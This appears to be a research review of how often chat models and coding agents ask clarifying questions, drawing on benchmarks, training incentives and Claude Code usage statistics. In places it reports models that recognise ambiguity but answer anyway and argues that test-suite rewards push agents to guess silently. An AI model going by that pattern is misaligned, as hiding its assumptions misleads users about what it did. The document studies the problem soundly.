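| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
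| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Eight of the ten models flagged between 60% and just over 80% of the ambiguous questions, yet seven of them gave an answer in more than 95% of their replies to those questions. GPT-4.1 flagged about 434 of the 575 ambiguous questions and asked a clarifying question in response to about two.

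Claude Haiku asked for clarification most often, but slightly more often when the question was clear than when it was ambiguous. Qwen2.5 14B also asked slightly more often about clear questions, so even the few requests for clarification these two models made seem to have had little to do with ambiguity.

Most of the models are old. The two Claude models are named as 3.5 Sonnet and 3.5 Haiku in the paper's text, but an appendix table lists versions of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 from autumn 2025, so the paper may have used those newer models.

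### How much the models recognise

Recognition of ambiguity is measured by how much more often a model flags ambiguous questions than clear ones, because a model that flagged every question would catch all the ambiguous ones without telling them apart from the rest. The difference is 24 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet, the best of the ten models, and averages about 12 points. For Qwen2.5 14B it is 1.5 points, so there is little sign that this model recognises ambiguity but answers anyway.

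Some questions that AmbigQA labels clear may have several readings. But the dataset also contains 2,460 rewrites of its ambiguous questions, each worded to leave only one reading. GPT-4o called 65% of these rewrites ambiguous and GPT-4.1 called 52% ambiguous, so labelling errors don't explain all the false alarms.

The prompt probably made the models more likely to call questions ambiguous. It defines a question as ambiguous if it could refer to different people, periods or contexts, which is true of many everyday questions, and the models had to list the possible readings. Even when they correctly called a question ambiguous, their reasons differed from people's. They pointed too often to names that several people share and too rarely to scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could mean a continent, a front or a single battle. A model that correctly recognises ambiguity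 may therefore still be unable to ask a useful clarifying question.

The weakness also appears outside AmbigQA. In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) had seven open models decide whether queries from CLAMBER, another set of clear and ambiguous queries, needed a clarifying question. Accuracy ranged from 53% to 62%, and a model trained for the task reached only 65%. The same open models scored 73% to 84% on IN3, a set of task instructions. But judging by the published scores, about 95 of its 108 instructions are vague, so a model that always asked would have scored 88%.

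Acting on such weak recognition could make a chat model worse. In the illustrative values used for the football request, a question lowers the value of the exchange by 0.15 and a wrong answer is worth 0.2. If the likelier reading has a probability of 60%, asking about an ambiguous request gains 0.17 over guessing, and asking about a clear one loses 0.15. If GPT-4.1 asked a question whenever it flagged a request, the average gain on ambiguous requests would be 0.755 × 0.17 = 0.128, and the average loss on clear ones would be 0.518 × 0.15 = 0.078. Users would benefit only if more than 38% of requests were ambiguous.

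Weak recognition of ambiguity doesn't explain a clarification rate near zero. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones well enough that, if they acted on the distinction, they would ask for clarification more than 0.3% or 2.3% of the time. "Knowing but not showing" is a fair description of these two models, although their ability to recognise ambiguity is weak.

### Did the answering task discourage questions?

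Su and Cardie include the prompts for judging ambiguity, labelling replies and classifying types of ambiguity, but not the prompt for answering. They write that the model "is asked to answer it directly". If the prompt used similar wording, the low clarification rates partly reflect the model following that instruction. The appendix also gives accuracy figures from a run with an option called "refuse_if_ambiguous", which the paper doesn't explain.

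The labels also don't cover hedged answers. A reply that named both Ronaldo and Burrow, or one that began "Assuming you mean soccer", would count as an ordinary answer even though it shows the user that the question has more than one reading. The study may therefore overstate how often models conceal the ambiguity, though not how often they don't ask.

The judge's labels also seem unreliable. The judge found an answer in 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions, a clarifying question in 0.3% and a refusal in none. At least 99.2% of the replies should therefore be labelled "only answered", but only 91.7% were, so at least 7.5% have contradictory labels. The error is probably in the "only answered" label, since spotting a question is easier. Even if the judge missed a question in every one of those replies, GPT-4.1 would have asked less than 8% of the time.

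Su and Cardie attribute the gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it to reward, but they did not test this, and a prompt that told the models to answer would produce the same gap. Repeating the answering task with a sentence added to the prompt that allows questions would at least show whether the prompt is the cause.

### Retrieved passages

Many assistants search the web or a set of documents before they reply. Su and Cardie tested the effect by repeating both tasks with Wikipedia passages that AmbigQA supplies for each question. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but the models asked for clarification even less often. On ambiguous questions, Claude Haiku's clarification rate fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, Claude Sonnet's fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and GPT-4o's fell to zero.

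The researchers suggest that passages act as a cue that the question is answerable. This is plausible and would be a problem in practice. If a search for the highest paid football player returned only pages about soccer, Ronaldo would seem a safe answer, even though those pages don't show which sport the user meant.

They also conclude that passages don't help models recognise ambiguous questions, because the share of these questions flagged as ambiguous stayed flat or fell for most models. But the share of clear questions wrongly flagged fell much further, so the average gap between the two rates grew from about 12 percentage points to 21. The gap grew for every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo. With passages, the models were better at recognising ambiguity but asked about it less often, which is better evidence for "knowing but not showing" than the results without passages.

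### Models released in 2026

Data on how often newer chat models ask for clarification are scarce. The most direct figures come from VagueBench, where all seven models asked about fewer than 11% of the vague requests.

Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on ambiguous AmbigQA questions without mentioning the ambiguity. The questions left an average of 1.26 details open. A simulated user had a preference for each detail, revealed it if the model asked, and corrected the model if it assumed something else. The paper reports no clarification rate, but GPT-5.4 made an average of 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation and Claude Opus 4.6 made 0.88. Both usually tried to answer in the first turn, as the older models did.

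The researchers then told GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity.

| GPT-5.4 on AmbigQA | No instruction | Told to ask | Refined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumptions per conversation | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Repeated questions per conversation | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.15 |
| Penalty for irrelevant questions | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Average length in turns | 1.90 | 4.20 | 2.10 |
| Conversations with none of these faults | 31.8% | 24.6% | 39.5% |
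| Final accuracy | 63.5% | 59.8% | 64.7% |

The plain instruction removed two-thirds of the wrong assumptions, but fewer conversations were free of faults because GPT-5.4 repeated itself and asked about details that didn't matter to the user. The refined prompt, based on a review of 600 earlier conversations from three benchmarks, balanced these problems better. Prompting alone therefore improved the model's questions, but even with the refined prompt, only four in ten conversations were free of faults.

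Asking made little difference to accuracy because the simulated user noticed every wrong assumption and corrected it, which took one turn. Real users miss some wrong assumptions, as the person given last year's salary might. Every test question was also ambiguous, so the study can't show how often the instruction would make GPT-5.4 ask needless questions when the user's request was clear.

Models can differ widely in how often they ask questions during longer tasks. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked the user at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. These were agent tasks with many steps, so the rates don't carry over to chat.

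### Answering too early over several turns

One clarifying question may not be enough, because users can respond vaguely or change the subject. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,020 ambiguous queries, each paired with a clarifying question. The simulated user's response to that question is precise, vague, off-topic, contradictory, factually wrong, or a refusal to clarify. At each turn, the model must choose between asking and answering. The correct choice at the first turn is to ask. At the second, the model should answer after a precise response or a refusal, and ask again after the other four.

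Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early, and that this tendency grows as the conversation goes on. Their results support this conclusion for only some models. The table shows how often six of the ten models chose to ask.

| Model | First turn | After a vague response | After a precise response | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.7% | 81.9% | 30.8% | 59.3% |
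| o3 | 71.8% | 73.3% | 44.1% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 95.5% | 51.3% | 85.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.1% | 94.8% | 63.2% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.1% | 85.1% | 29.6% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.4% | 36.5% | 3.4% | 27.1% |

Qwen2.5 7B fits the conclusion. It usually asked once and then answered, except after an off-topic response from the user, when it asked again 60.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash instead asked too often at the second turn. They almost always asked again when they should have, but also did so more than half the time after a precise response, and Gemini asked again 85.5% of the time after a user declined to clarify. Some of the repeat questions may be sensible. A user who asks how to reach London and then specifies "by train" still hasn't said where the journey starts.

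Scores fall over the conversation largely because of how they are calculated. GPT-4.1's published score falls from 77.7% at the first turn to 56.9% at the second, but the paper's breakdown by type of user shows that it scored 72.1% on the second decision alone. Multiplying 77.7% by 72.1% gives 56.0%, and the same calculation comes within a point of the published second-turn score for all ten models. The published score apparently counts a conversation as correct only if every decision so far was correct, so it would fall even if the model chose equally well at each turn.

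The third turn includes only the four kinds of user who call for another question. At that turn, scores rose for Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. They fell steeply for Qwen2.5 7B (to 20.9%), Llama 3.1 8B (to 22.0%) and Qwen2.5 72B (to 37.4%), so answering too early over several turns is mainly a problem in these three models.

The first-turn figures are also relevant to "knowing but not showing". GPT-4.1 chose to ask a clarifying question for about 78% of these ambiguous queries when asking was one of two options, and for about 0.3% of Su and Cardie's. The queries differ, and many in ClarifyMT-Bench are obviously vague ("Help me write a report"), but a difference this large suggests that the wording of the task strongly affects how often the model asks.

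### Clarification in real chat logs

Test questions may not resemble what people type. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examines 55,344 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models, and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. It compares them with 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o mini labelled the messages.

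The paper's claim that assistants are three times less likely than users to clarify comes from comparing two roles in a conversation. The chat models, as assistants, clarified in 2% of their turns, and the users in 6%. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also clarified in 2% of their turns.

That doesn't mean the models asked often enough. Their users restated or corrected a request in about 23% of turns, compared with 7% in MultiWOZ, so more was going wrong and the models still asked no more often. Part of the difference may come from the subject matter, since booking a hotel is more predictable than most WildChat requests. The models also gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Some of the extra material may be there to cover different possible meanings of the request.

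The 2% figure is rough. "Clarification" here also includes statements that clear up a misunderstanding, so the share of turns with a clarifying question may be lower. The researchers checked GPT-4o mini's labels on a sample that contained only seven clarifications, and the labels scored 0.67 out of 1 on them. The human annotators had also disagreed at first about which questions were clarifications and which were follow-ups.

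Shaikh and colleagues also built a test called RIFTS from WildChat's opening messages. They trained a model to predict from the first message alone whether the user would later have to correct, clarify or follow up, and kept the messages with the most confident predictions. On those that seemed to need a clarifying question, seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asked one only 2% to 3% of the time on average. The highest rate was 8%, from o3-mini on the milder cases. But the predictions were weak, scoring 0.61 where guessing scores 0.5. For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" was labelled as needing a question, though a model can reasonably answer it with a list of causes.

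The paper also suggests a cause unrelated to raters. It cites earlier work in which models without instruction training already tended to follow instructions, probably because pretraining data contains many examples of this. If so, part of the habit of answering could predate both SFT and preference training. This is hard to reconcile with the result for untuned Llama 7B, which asked clarifying questions as often as human supporters did when it wrote their next message. But it was continuing transcripts of two people talking, and a base model may continue a request to an assistant quite differently.

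## Coding agents given incomplete tasks

A coding agent is a language model inside a program, called a harness, that lets it read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Developers often give these models agentic training on top of SFT and preference training. In agentic training, the model uses its tools to work through tasks and earns a reward for completing them. This could make the model more inclined to guess, or it could teach the model that wrong guesses reduce its reward. The published tests of coding agents can't show which happens, because they compare different finished models. They do measure an agent's willingness to ask separately from its skill at asking. One model never asked questions when asking was optional, but asked more than any other model when asking was required.

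### What a passed test suite rewards

Suppose an agent trains on a software repository with a described bug, and the reward is 1 if its fix passes automated tests and 0 otherwise. The description leaves out a detail, and there is no user to supply it. If the likeliest guess passes the tests 30% of the time, writing the code earns 0.3 on average. Asking a question earns 0, because nobody replies and the question contains no code. Guessing was better for the user in the football request only when the likelier reading had a probability above 81%, using the illustrative values. In this training setup, guessing earns more than asking whenever it has any chance of passing the tests.

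Preference training can reward a model for asking a clarifying question, since a rater can like a good question, but a test suite only runs code and so gives the model no credit for asking.

The choice of training tasks can add to the effect. SWE-bench Verified, a standard test for coding agents, has 500 real GitHub issues (bug reports and requests for changes), and its makers kept only issues that human annotators judged sufficiently specified. A developer who picked training tasks in the same way would leave the model few occasions to ask, much as Zhipu AI's filter did for its chat model. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) argues that benchmarks of this kind also push agents to guess, because the score counts passed tests without penalising guesses. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) says that current agents are mainly optimised to work on their own. These are claims about incentives,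 not measurements of what training did to a particular model.

The opposing argument is that wrong guesses do more harm in long tasks. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that later work builds on an agent's early assumptions, so a mistake takes more work to correct the longer it goes unnoticed. Long tasks also tend to have more gaps. If an agent guesses each of three independent details correctly 60% of the time, it gets all three right in only 22% of tasks. With the football values (0.2 for a wrong result, 0.15 subtracted for the trouble of a question), guessing is then worth 0.37 to the user, down from 0.68 with a single gap. One message that asks about all three details is still worth 0.85.

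The harm from a wrong guess is a good reason for an agent to ask, but it affects training only if it enters the reward. An agent that trains without a user has no one to ask, so it can only learn to guess better or to look for the missing detail in the code. If it learns to find the detail, it will ask less often and serve its users better, so a drop in questions after agentic training would not by itself mean that the model had learned to guess.

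### Training with a simulated user

Researchers have begun to publish training methods in which an agent can ask and get a reply. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, train an agent by running the same task several times from the same point. In some runs the agent first asks a particular question, and in others it carries on by itself. The value of the question is the difference between the two average results:

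value of asking = average result after asking − average result after carrying on.

Suppose a software agent must choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user has to arrive is valuable because the answer could change the choice, whereas asking about the user's favourite airline would only reveal something about the user. A question's value also depends on the agent's ability to use the answer, so Huang and colleagues measure the value of questions again as training changes the agent.

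The method was tested on a small model, Qwen3-4B, with travel planning, customer service and similar tasks, and it had the best average score in all ten settings. The reported results are task scores rather than how often the agent asked. On one of the tests, IN3, a model can score well by asking about everything.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a related approach for τ-Bench, a test in which an agent uses tools to handle requests from simulated customers. The approach trains the agent with a reward that favours questions expected to reduce uncertainty about the user's goal.

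Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) found that hiding some details of SWE-bench issues cut a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then used reinforcement learning to train CLARITI, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that questions the user before the coding agent starts. The reward favours questions about details that matter for the fix and that a typical user could answer. GPT-5 played the user in the evaluation. The agent solved about as many issues with CLARITI's questions as with GPT-5's (36.8%), and CLARITI asked 3.0 questions on average, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

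These methods show that training can reward useful questions if someone is there to answer them. Public information doesn't establish whether the developers of leading coding agents train this way, and CLARITI does not change the coding agent's own habits.

### Permission and encouragement to ask

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how often coding agents ask clarifying questions when they can. GPT-4o shortened each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified to a summary that left out much of the detail. The agents worked in OpenHands, an open-source harness, and could question a simulated user, also GPT-4o, that had the full issue and replied that it didn't know when asked about anything not in it.

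Each agent received either the full issue or the summary, with one of three instructions. Under the neutral instruction, the agent could ask if anything was unclear. Under the moderate one, it had to check that it had all the necessary information and go ahead only once everything was clear. Under the strong one, it was told that asking was critical to success. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report how often each agent missed a necessary question or asked a needless one. Those rates give the following shares of issues on which each agent asked.

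| Model | Summary, neutral | Summary, moderate | Summary, strong | Full issue, neutral | Full issue, moderate | Full issue, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 58% | 82% | 8% | 10% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 91% | 90% | 0% | 24% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 10% | 34% | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 17% | 6% | 30% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 91% | 94% | 46% | 95% | 93% |
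| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Encouraging models to ask questions had a different effect on almost every model. Claude Sonnet 3.5 went from asking questions on one summary in five to nine in ten, but it also began to ask them on a quarter of the full issues. Llama asked equally often on both kinds, so its questions did not depend on whether details were missing. DeepSeek-V2 asked less often as the prompt encouraged it more, which the researchers call counterintuitive.

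The two Claude Sonnet models were the best at telling summaries from full issues, though each needed a different prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 asked about summaries 79 percentage points more often than about full issues under the strong prompt, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had a gap of 67 points under the moderate prompt. The best chat models in Su and Cardie's test had a gap of 24 points when they only had to label a question as ambiguous. But the summaries were easy to recognise because GPT-4o had removed code snippets and error messages more thoroughly than people do when they write vague issues. Even so, most of the models couldn't reliably tell a summary from a full issue.

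None of these figures measures how often agents ask by default, because even the neutral prompt tells the agent that it may ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues write that models almost never interact without such a prompt, but they give no rate, and they had disabled interaction in the setting without instructions. They also counted only questions asked in the first three turns, which could miss an agent that read the code for longer before asking.

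When a further prompt required models to ask questions, Qwen 3 Coder averaged 6.0 per issue, the most of any model, and got the most new information from the simulated user. It had asked none under the three milder prompts, so the cause was not a lack of skill at writing questions. It did use some replies poorly, often searching the repository for files after the user had told it which ones to change.

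Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.0 questions per issue and obtained almost as much information, because it explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. With the answers, it solved 89% as many issues as it did with the full descriptions, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about details of the code that a user was unlikely to know.

### Questions about short programming problems

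*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models' willingness to ask questions on smaller tasks. Two PhD students took problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming puzzles with hidden tests, and deleted one to three necessary details from each. One problem asks for "the square of A + B" without specifying whether to square the sum or only A. The 419 resulting problems lack 690 details in total, about 1.65 each.

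Under the prompt, the model had to ask exactly one question if it found the problem ambiguous, and otherwise return the finished code. When a question matched one of the deleted details, the model received that detail and could ask again, for up to six rounds. Models that followed the instruction perfectly would have averaged about 1.65 questions.

| Model | Questions per problem | Passed tests, complete problems | Passed tests, incomplete problems |
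|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 35.0% | 27.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 48.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 43.8% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 50.0% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 47.5% | 27.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 0.24 | 50.0% | 34.3% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.70 | 52.5% | 41.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked roughly one question for every three or four problems, although the prompt told it to ask whenever something was unclear. It asked for clarification on about 75% of the ambiguous chat queries in ClarifyMT-Bench, so its willingness to ask seems to depend heavily on the kind of task. Turning on its reasoning mode, which lets it work through a problem at length before replying, made no real difference.

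Asking more questions did not clearly help. DeepSeek-V3.2 asked five times as many as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its score fell by about as much when details were missing (10.9 points against 10.6). These drops are rough estimates. The scores on complete problems are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests that they come from only 80 problems and have a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

A model might also have asked no questions because it remembered the original problem. The puzzles are public, and Fang and colleagues warn that some models may have seen them in training. If so, a low question rate would be less of a fault, and less typical of how models work on a user's private code.

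The models here had no files to search or code to run, and Fang and colleagues say the results describe models, not full agent systems.

### Key questions that agents miss

*CONTRA* tests the newer models GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same problems. With the original prompt, they asked on average for only 19.3% of the deleted details. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for the most, at 31.8%, and the others asked for between 14% and 16%.

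GPT-5.5 asked few questions, but most of them were useful. The published percentages all fit a total of 463 deleted details, so the comparison probably covered only part of the benchmark. Based on that total, GPT-5.5 asked 118 questions, fewer than one for every three problems, and 70 of them were about a deleted detail.

Fang and colleagues also tried ways to make the same models find more questions without further training. In their own method, the model lists many candidate questions and discards those that are irrelevant or that the problem already answers. For each remaining question, the model writes several programs based on one plausible answer and several based on another. The method keeps the question if the two sets of programs give consistently different outputs on the same inputs. A final step checks whether the user's earlier replies have already answered it. For the football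 request, this method would keep "Which sport do you mean?" because the answer changes the result.

The method nearly doubled the average share of details found, from 19.3% to 38.0%, and slightly raised the share of questions that were on target, from 41.6% to 45.4%. The models could therefore ask many more useful questions than they did when the prompt only told them to ask about ambiguity.

*Ask or Assume?* uses one agent to look for missing information and another to write the code. On vague versions of SWE-bench Verified issues, Edwards and Schuster found that the pair, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands, solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent using the same model. They report that the pair asked little on simple tasks and more on complex ones. The gain was smaller when Fang and colleagues tried the approach on their programming problems. The two-agent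 approach found 23.6% of the deleted details, compared with 19.3% for the original prompt, but only 33% of its questions were on target, down from 42%.

Better questions led to only slightly more passed tests. With the *CONTRA* method, GPT-5.5 asked about 100 more of the deleted details than with the original prompt, but the share of problems it solved rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 56.1% to 57.3%. So even if a training environment included a cooperative simulated user, rewarding passed tests would give models very little incentive to ask questions on problems like these, either because they can guess the missing details or because they fail for other reasons.

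An agent can also guess and then tell the user what it assumed. Fang and colleagues built a plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that lists such decisions once the work is done. In one demonstration, a developer asks for support for the Brotli compression format. The agent adds it, and the plugin reports that the change also makes the software accept other formats, which the developer hadn't mentioned. On 40 small tasks, the share of decisions reported with an explanation of the gap in the request, the agent's choice and an alternative rose from 2.9% to 46.3%.

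Reports like this address the main weakness of guessing first, which is that it works well only if users notice wrong guesses. But they arrive after the work is done, and the developer still has to read them.

### Agents ordered to clarify: SWE-Clar

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tests what agents can do when the task includes asking questions. Its 100 tasks are based on real software projects that each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The agent starts with an incomplete request from the client and a folder of files. It questions a simulated client, with no limit on how long, then writes the software without further help. A second model checks the client's replies before the agent sees them.

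The implementation score is the share of tasks in which the software passes every test. For the clarification score, a separate copy of the agent answers questions about what the client wants, such as which cancellations qualify for a refund, and a judge model compares its answers with reference answers. There are 512 questions in all, and a partly correct answer earns half a point.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest clarification score, 87.5%, and passed the most tasks, 67%. The other eight models scored 71.8% to 84.3% for clarification and passed 39% to 63% of the tasks.

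The clarification score measures how much the agent understands, whatever the source, rather than how many questions it asks. Li and colleagues tested two cheaper models with no client, and both still earned a fair number of points from the initial request and the files.

| Model and condition | Clarification score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no client | 41.4% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, client to question | 71.8% | 49% |
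| GPT-5.6 Luna, complete requirements | 93.1% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, no client | 35.1% | 5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, client to question | 73.2% | 39% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, complete requirements | 96.2% | 71% |

Questions made a very large difference here, unlike in the programming puzzles. The tests check details that an agent can hardly guess, such as how to start the program and the format of its output. So the value of asking depends on how much of the task the agent could have worked out alone. Agents that seem good at guessing on public puzzles may do much worse on a client's new project.

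Even under orders to clarify, agents stopped early. When they finished questioning the client, they had on average obtained full information on only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. (Li and colleagues left out conversations of unusual length.)

Li and colleagues also let the two cheaper models ask questions at any time while writing the code. Both did worse than when they asked everything first. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 26% of the tasks instead of 49%, and GLM-5.3 Flash passed 13% instead of 39%. The researchers suggest that the agents confused their old assumptions with the client's newer replies. If so, an agent that guesses and plans to ask later may not recover fully, which supports the argument that early wrong guesses do lasting harm.

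None of this shows whether GPT-6 Astra asks questions without being told to. The system prompt tells the agent to ask the client about missing agreements. The agent may inspect files but can't write the software until it declares that it has finished asking, so it can't start coding on a guess, which is the usual alternative to asking. An agent that never asks questions by default could score 87.5% under these conditions, just as Qwen 3 Coder went from no questions to six per issue when the prompt required them.

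### Agentic training and the effect of the harness

None of these studies tests one model before and after agentic training, so its effect on asking is unknown. The closest comparisons involve different models. Under the neutral prompt in Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked questions on about 19% of the vague issues, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 56%. We would expect the newer, more capable agent to ask less if training for task completion always suppressed questions. But Qwen 3 Coder, which performs about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench, asked no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that some training approaches discourage questions, but these models also differ in their pretraining data, example replies and preference training. Their developers have not published how much agentic training each received.

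A developer could run the missing test cheaply by giving the same vague issues to the last version of a model before agentic training and the first version after it, in the same harness and with no instructions about asking questions. About 200 issues per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the question rate from 20% to 10% at the usual significance threshold. Testing both versions on complete descriptions of the same issues would show whether the model had stopped asking useful questions or needless ones.

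Keeping the harness fixed matters because its instructions and tools affect how often an agent asks clarifying questions. Fang and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B in both Claude Code and OpenHands on the programming problems, with the same limit of five questions.

| Harness, same model | Deleted details found | Questions on target | Complete problems with a needless question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 6.3% | 20.9% | 5.0% |
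| OpenHands | 8.4% | 14.3% | 32.5% |

The percentages work out to about 139 questions in Claude Code and 272 in OpenHands. The model's weights were the same in both, so the difference must come from the surrounding software or random variation. Two commercial coding agents could therefore differ this much even if their models had learned the same habits. These tests used only simulated users, so finding out how often an agent stops to ask a person would require records of real use.

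## Claude Code in use: how often a deployed agent stops to ask

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in real use, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification on complex tasks more often than its users interrupt it. A secondary account puts the rates at 16.4% and 7.1% of turns. However, only a minority of these stops clearly concern what the user meant, and a smaller independent dataset shows a much lower rate of asking.

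### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic analysed about 500,000 interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The researchers could not read the sessions for privacy reasons, so Claude labelled them.

On the most complex goals, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. Interruptions also became more common as goals grew harder, but more slowly. Anthropic gives the rates only in a chart. Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, gives figures of 16.4% and 7.1%, presumably read from the chart. These are plausible, and the first would put the clarification rate on the simplest goals below 8.2%.

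Anthropic gives a margin of error under 0.9 percentage points for every complexity level. A sample of about 6,500 turns would be enough for that, so the most complex goals could be a small part of the data, and 16.4% should not be read as Claude Code's usual rate. Labelling errors probably matter more than sampling error. For example, if the labelling model was given the whole session, a long exchange of questions and answers could have made the goal look complex.

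Anthropic interprets the rise with complexity as a sign that Claude has "some calibration about its own uncertainty". Longer turns could also produce the rise, because they give Claude more chances to ask. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions, found that Claude took about eight actions per turn when the user made most of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. If Claude had a 1% chance of asking at each action, regardless of its uncertainty, the share of turns in which it asked would nearly double, from 7.7% with eight actions to 14.9% with 16.

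Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The usage figures can't show whether it does because, unlike the controlled tests of Fang and colleagues, they don't measure whether each question was needed.

### Why Claude Code stops

Anthropic had Claude work out the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns and group similar ones. The five most common account for 92% of stops. The last column of the table shows each share multiplied by 16.4%, which assumes each reason is equally common at every level of complexity.

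| Reason for stopping | Share of stops | Implied share of turns on the most complex goals |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between proposed approaches | 35% | 5.7% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | 3.4% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | 2.1% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | 2.0% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | 1.8% |

Only the 13% are clearly clarifying questions in the sense used here. When Claude asks for test results or a password, it needs them to do the work, and when it asks for approval, it is checking a decision it has already made.

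The 35% of stops that offer the user a choice are harder to classify. "Should the app store its data locally or on a server?" is about what the user wants, and the answer may matter as much as any detail missing from the original request. "Shall I fix this with a patch or a rewrite?" may be about a technical choice on which the user has no view. If all these choices counted as clarifying questions, such questions would make up 48% of stops, or about 8% of turns on the most complex goals. If none did, they would make up about 2% of those turns.

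Users most often interrupt to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and next most often because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Under the same assumption about complexity, users interrupted with missing context or corrections in 2.3% of turns on the most complex goals, and Claude asked about a vague request in 2.1%. So Claude doesn't seem to catch gaps in a request much more often than users step in to fix a problem, although the headline rates suggest a ratio of more than two to one.

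### A lower rate in public sessions

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions for *SWE-chat* from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. In those sessions, the agent asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote, and users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. Baumann and colleagues call the gap with Anthropic's figures surprising. Users also interrupted more often than Claude asked, the reverse of the order in Anthropic's figures.

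Part of the gap arises because the 16.4% covers only the most complex goals, while the 3% covers all turns. In SWE-chat, agents asked in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written or changed, and in 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested. But 6.8% is well below 16.4%, and the difference in goals can't easily explain the reversed order.

The two studies probably also count different things. Claude Code has a tool called AskUserQuestion, which gives the user a set of options, and Baumann and colleagues use a call to this tool as their example of an agent stopping to ask. Across all agents, the dataset records 8,601 uses of the tool and about 229,000 user prompts, or one use for every 27 prompts, roughly in line with a rate of 3%. If they counted only calls to the tool, their figures would leave out questions typed at the end of an ordinary reply, which Anthropic's could include.

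The developers also differ. Those in SWE-chat are early adopters of a logging tool who work on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from the logging company's own repository. The most common type of user gives precise technical instructions and corrects details, which leaves an agent less to ask about. SWE-chat omits sessions whose output the developer abandoned entirely, some of which may have failed because the agent guessed wrong.

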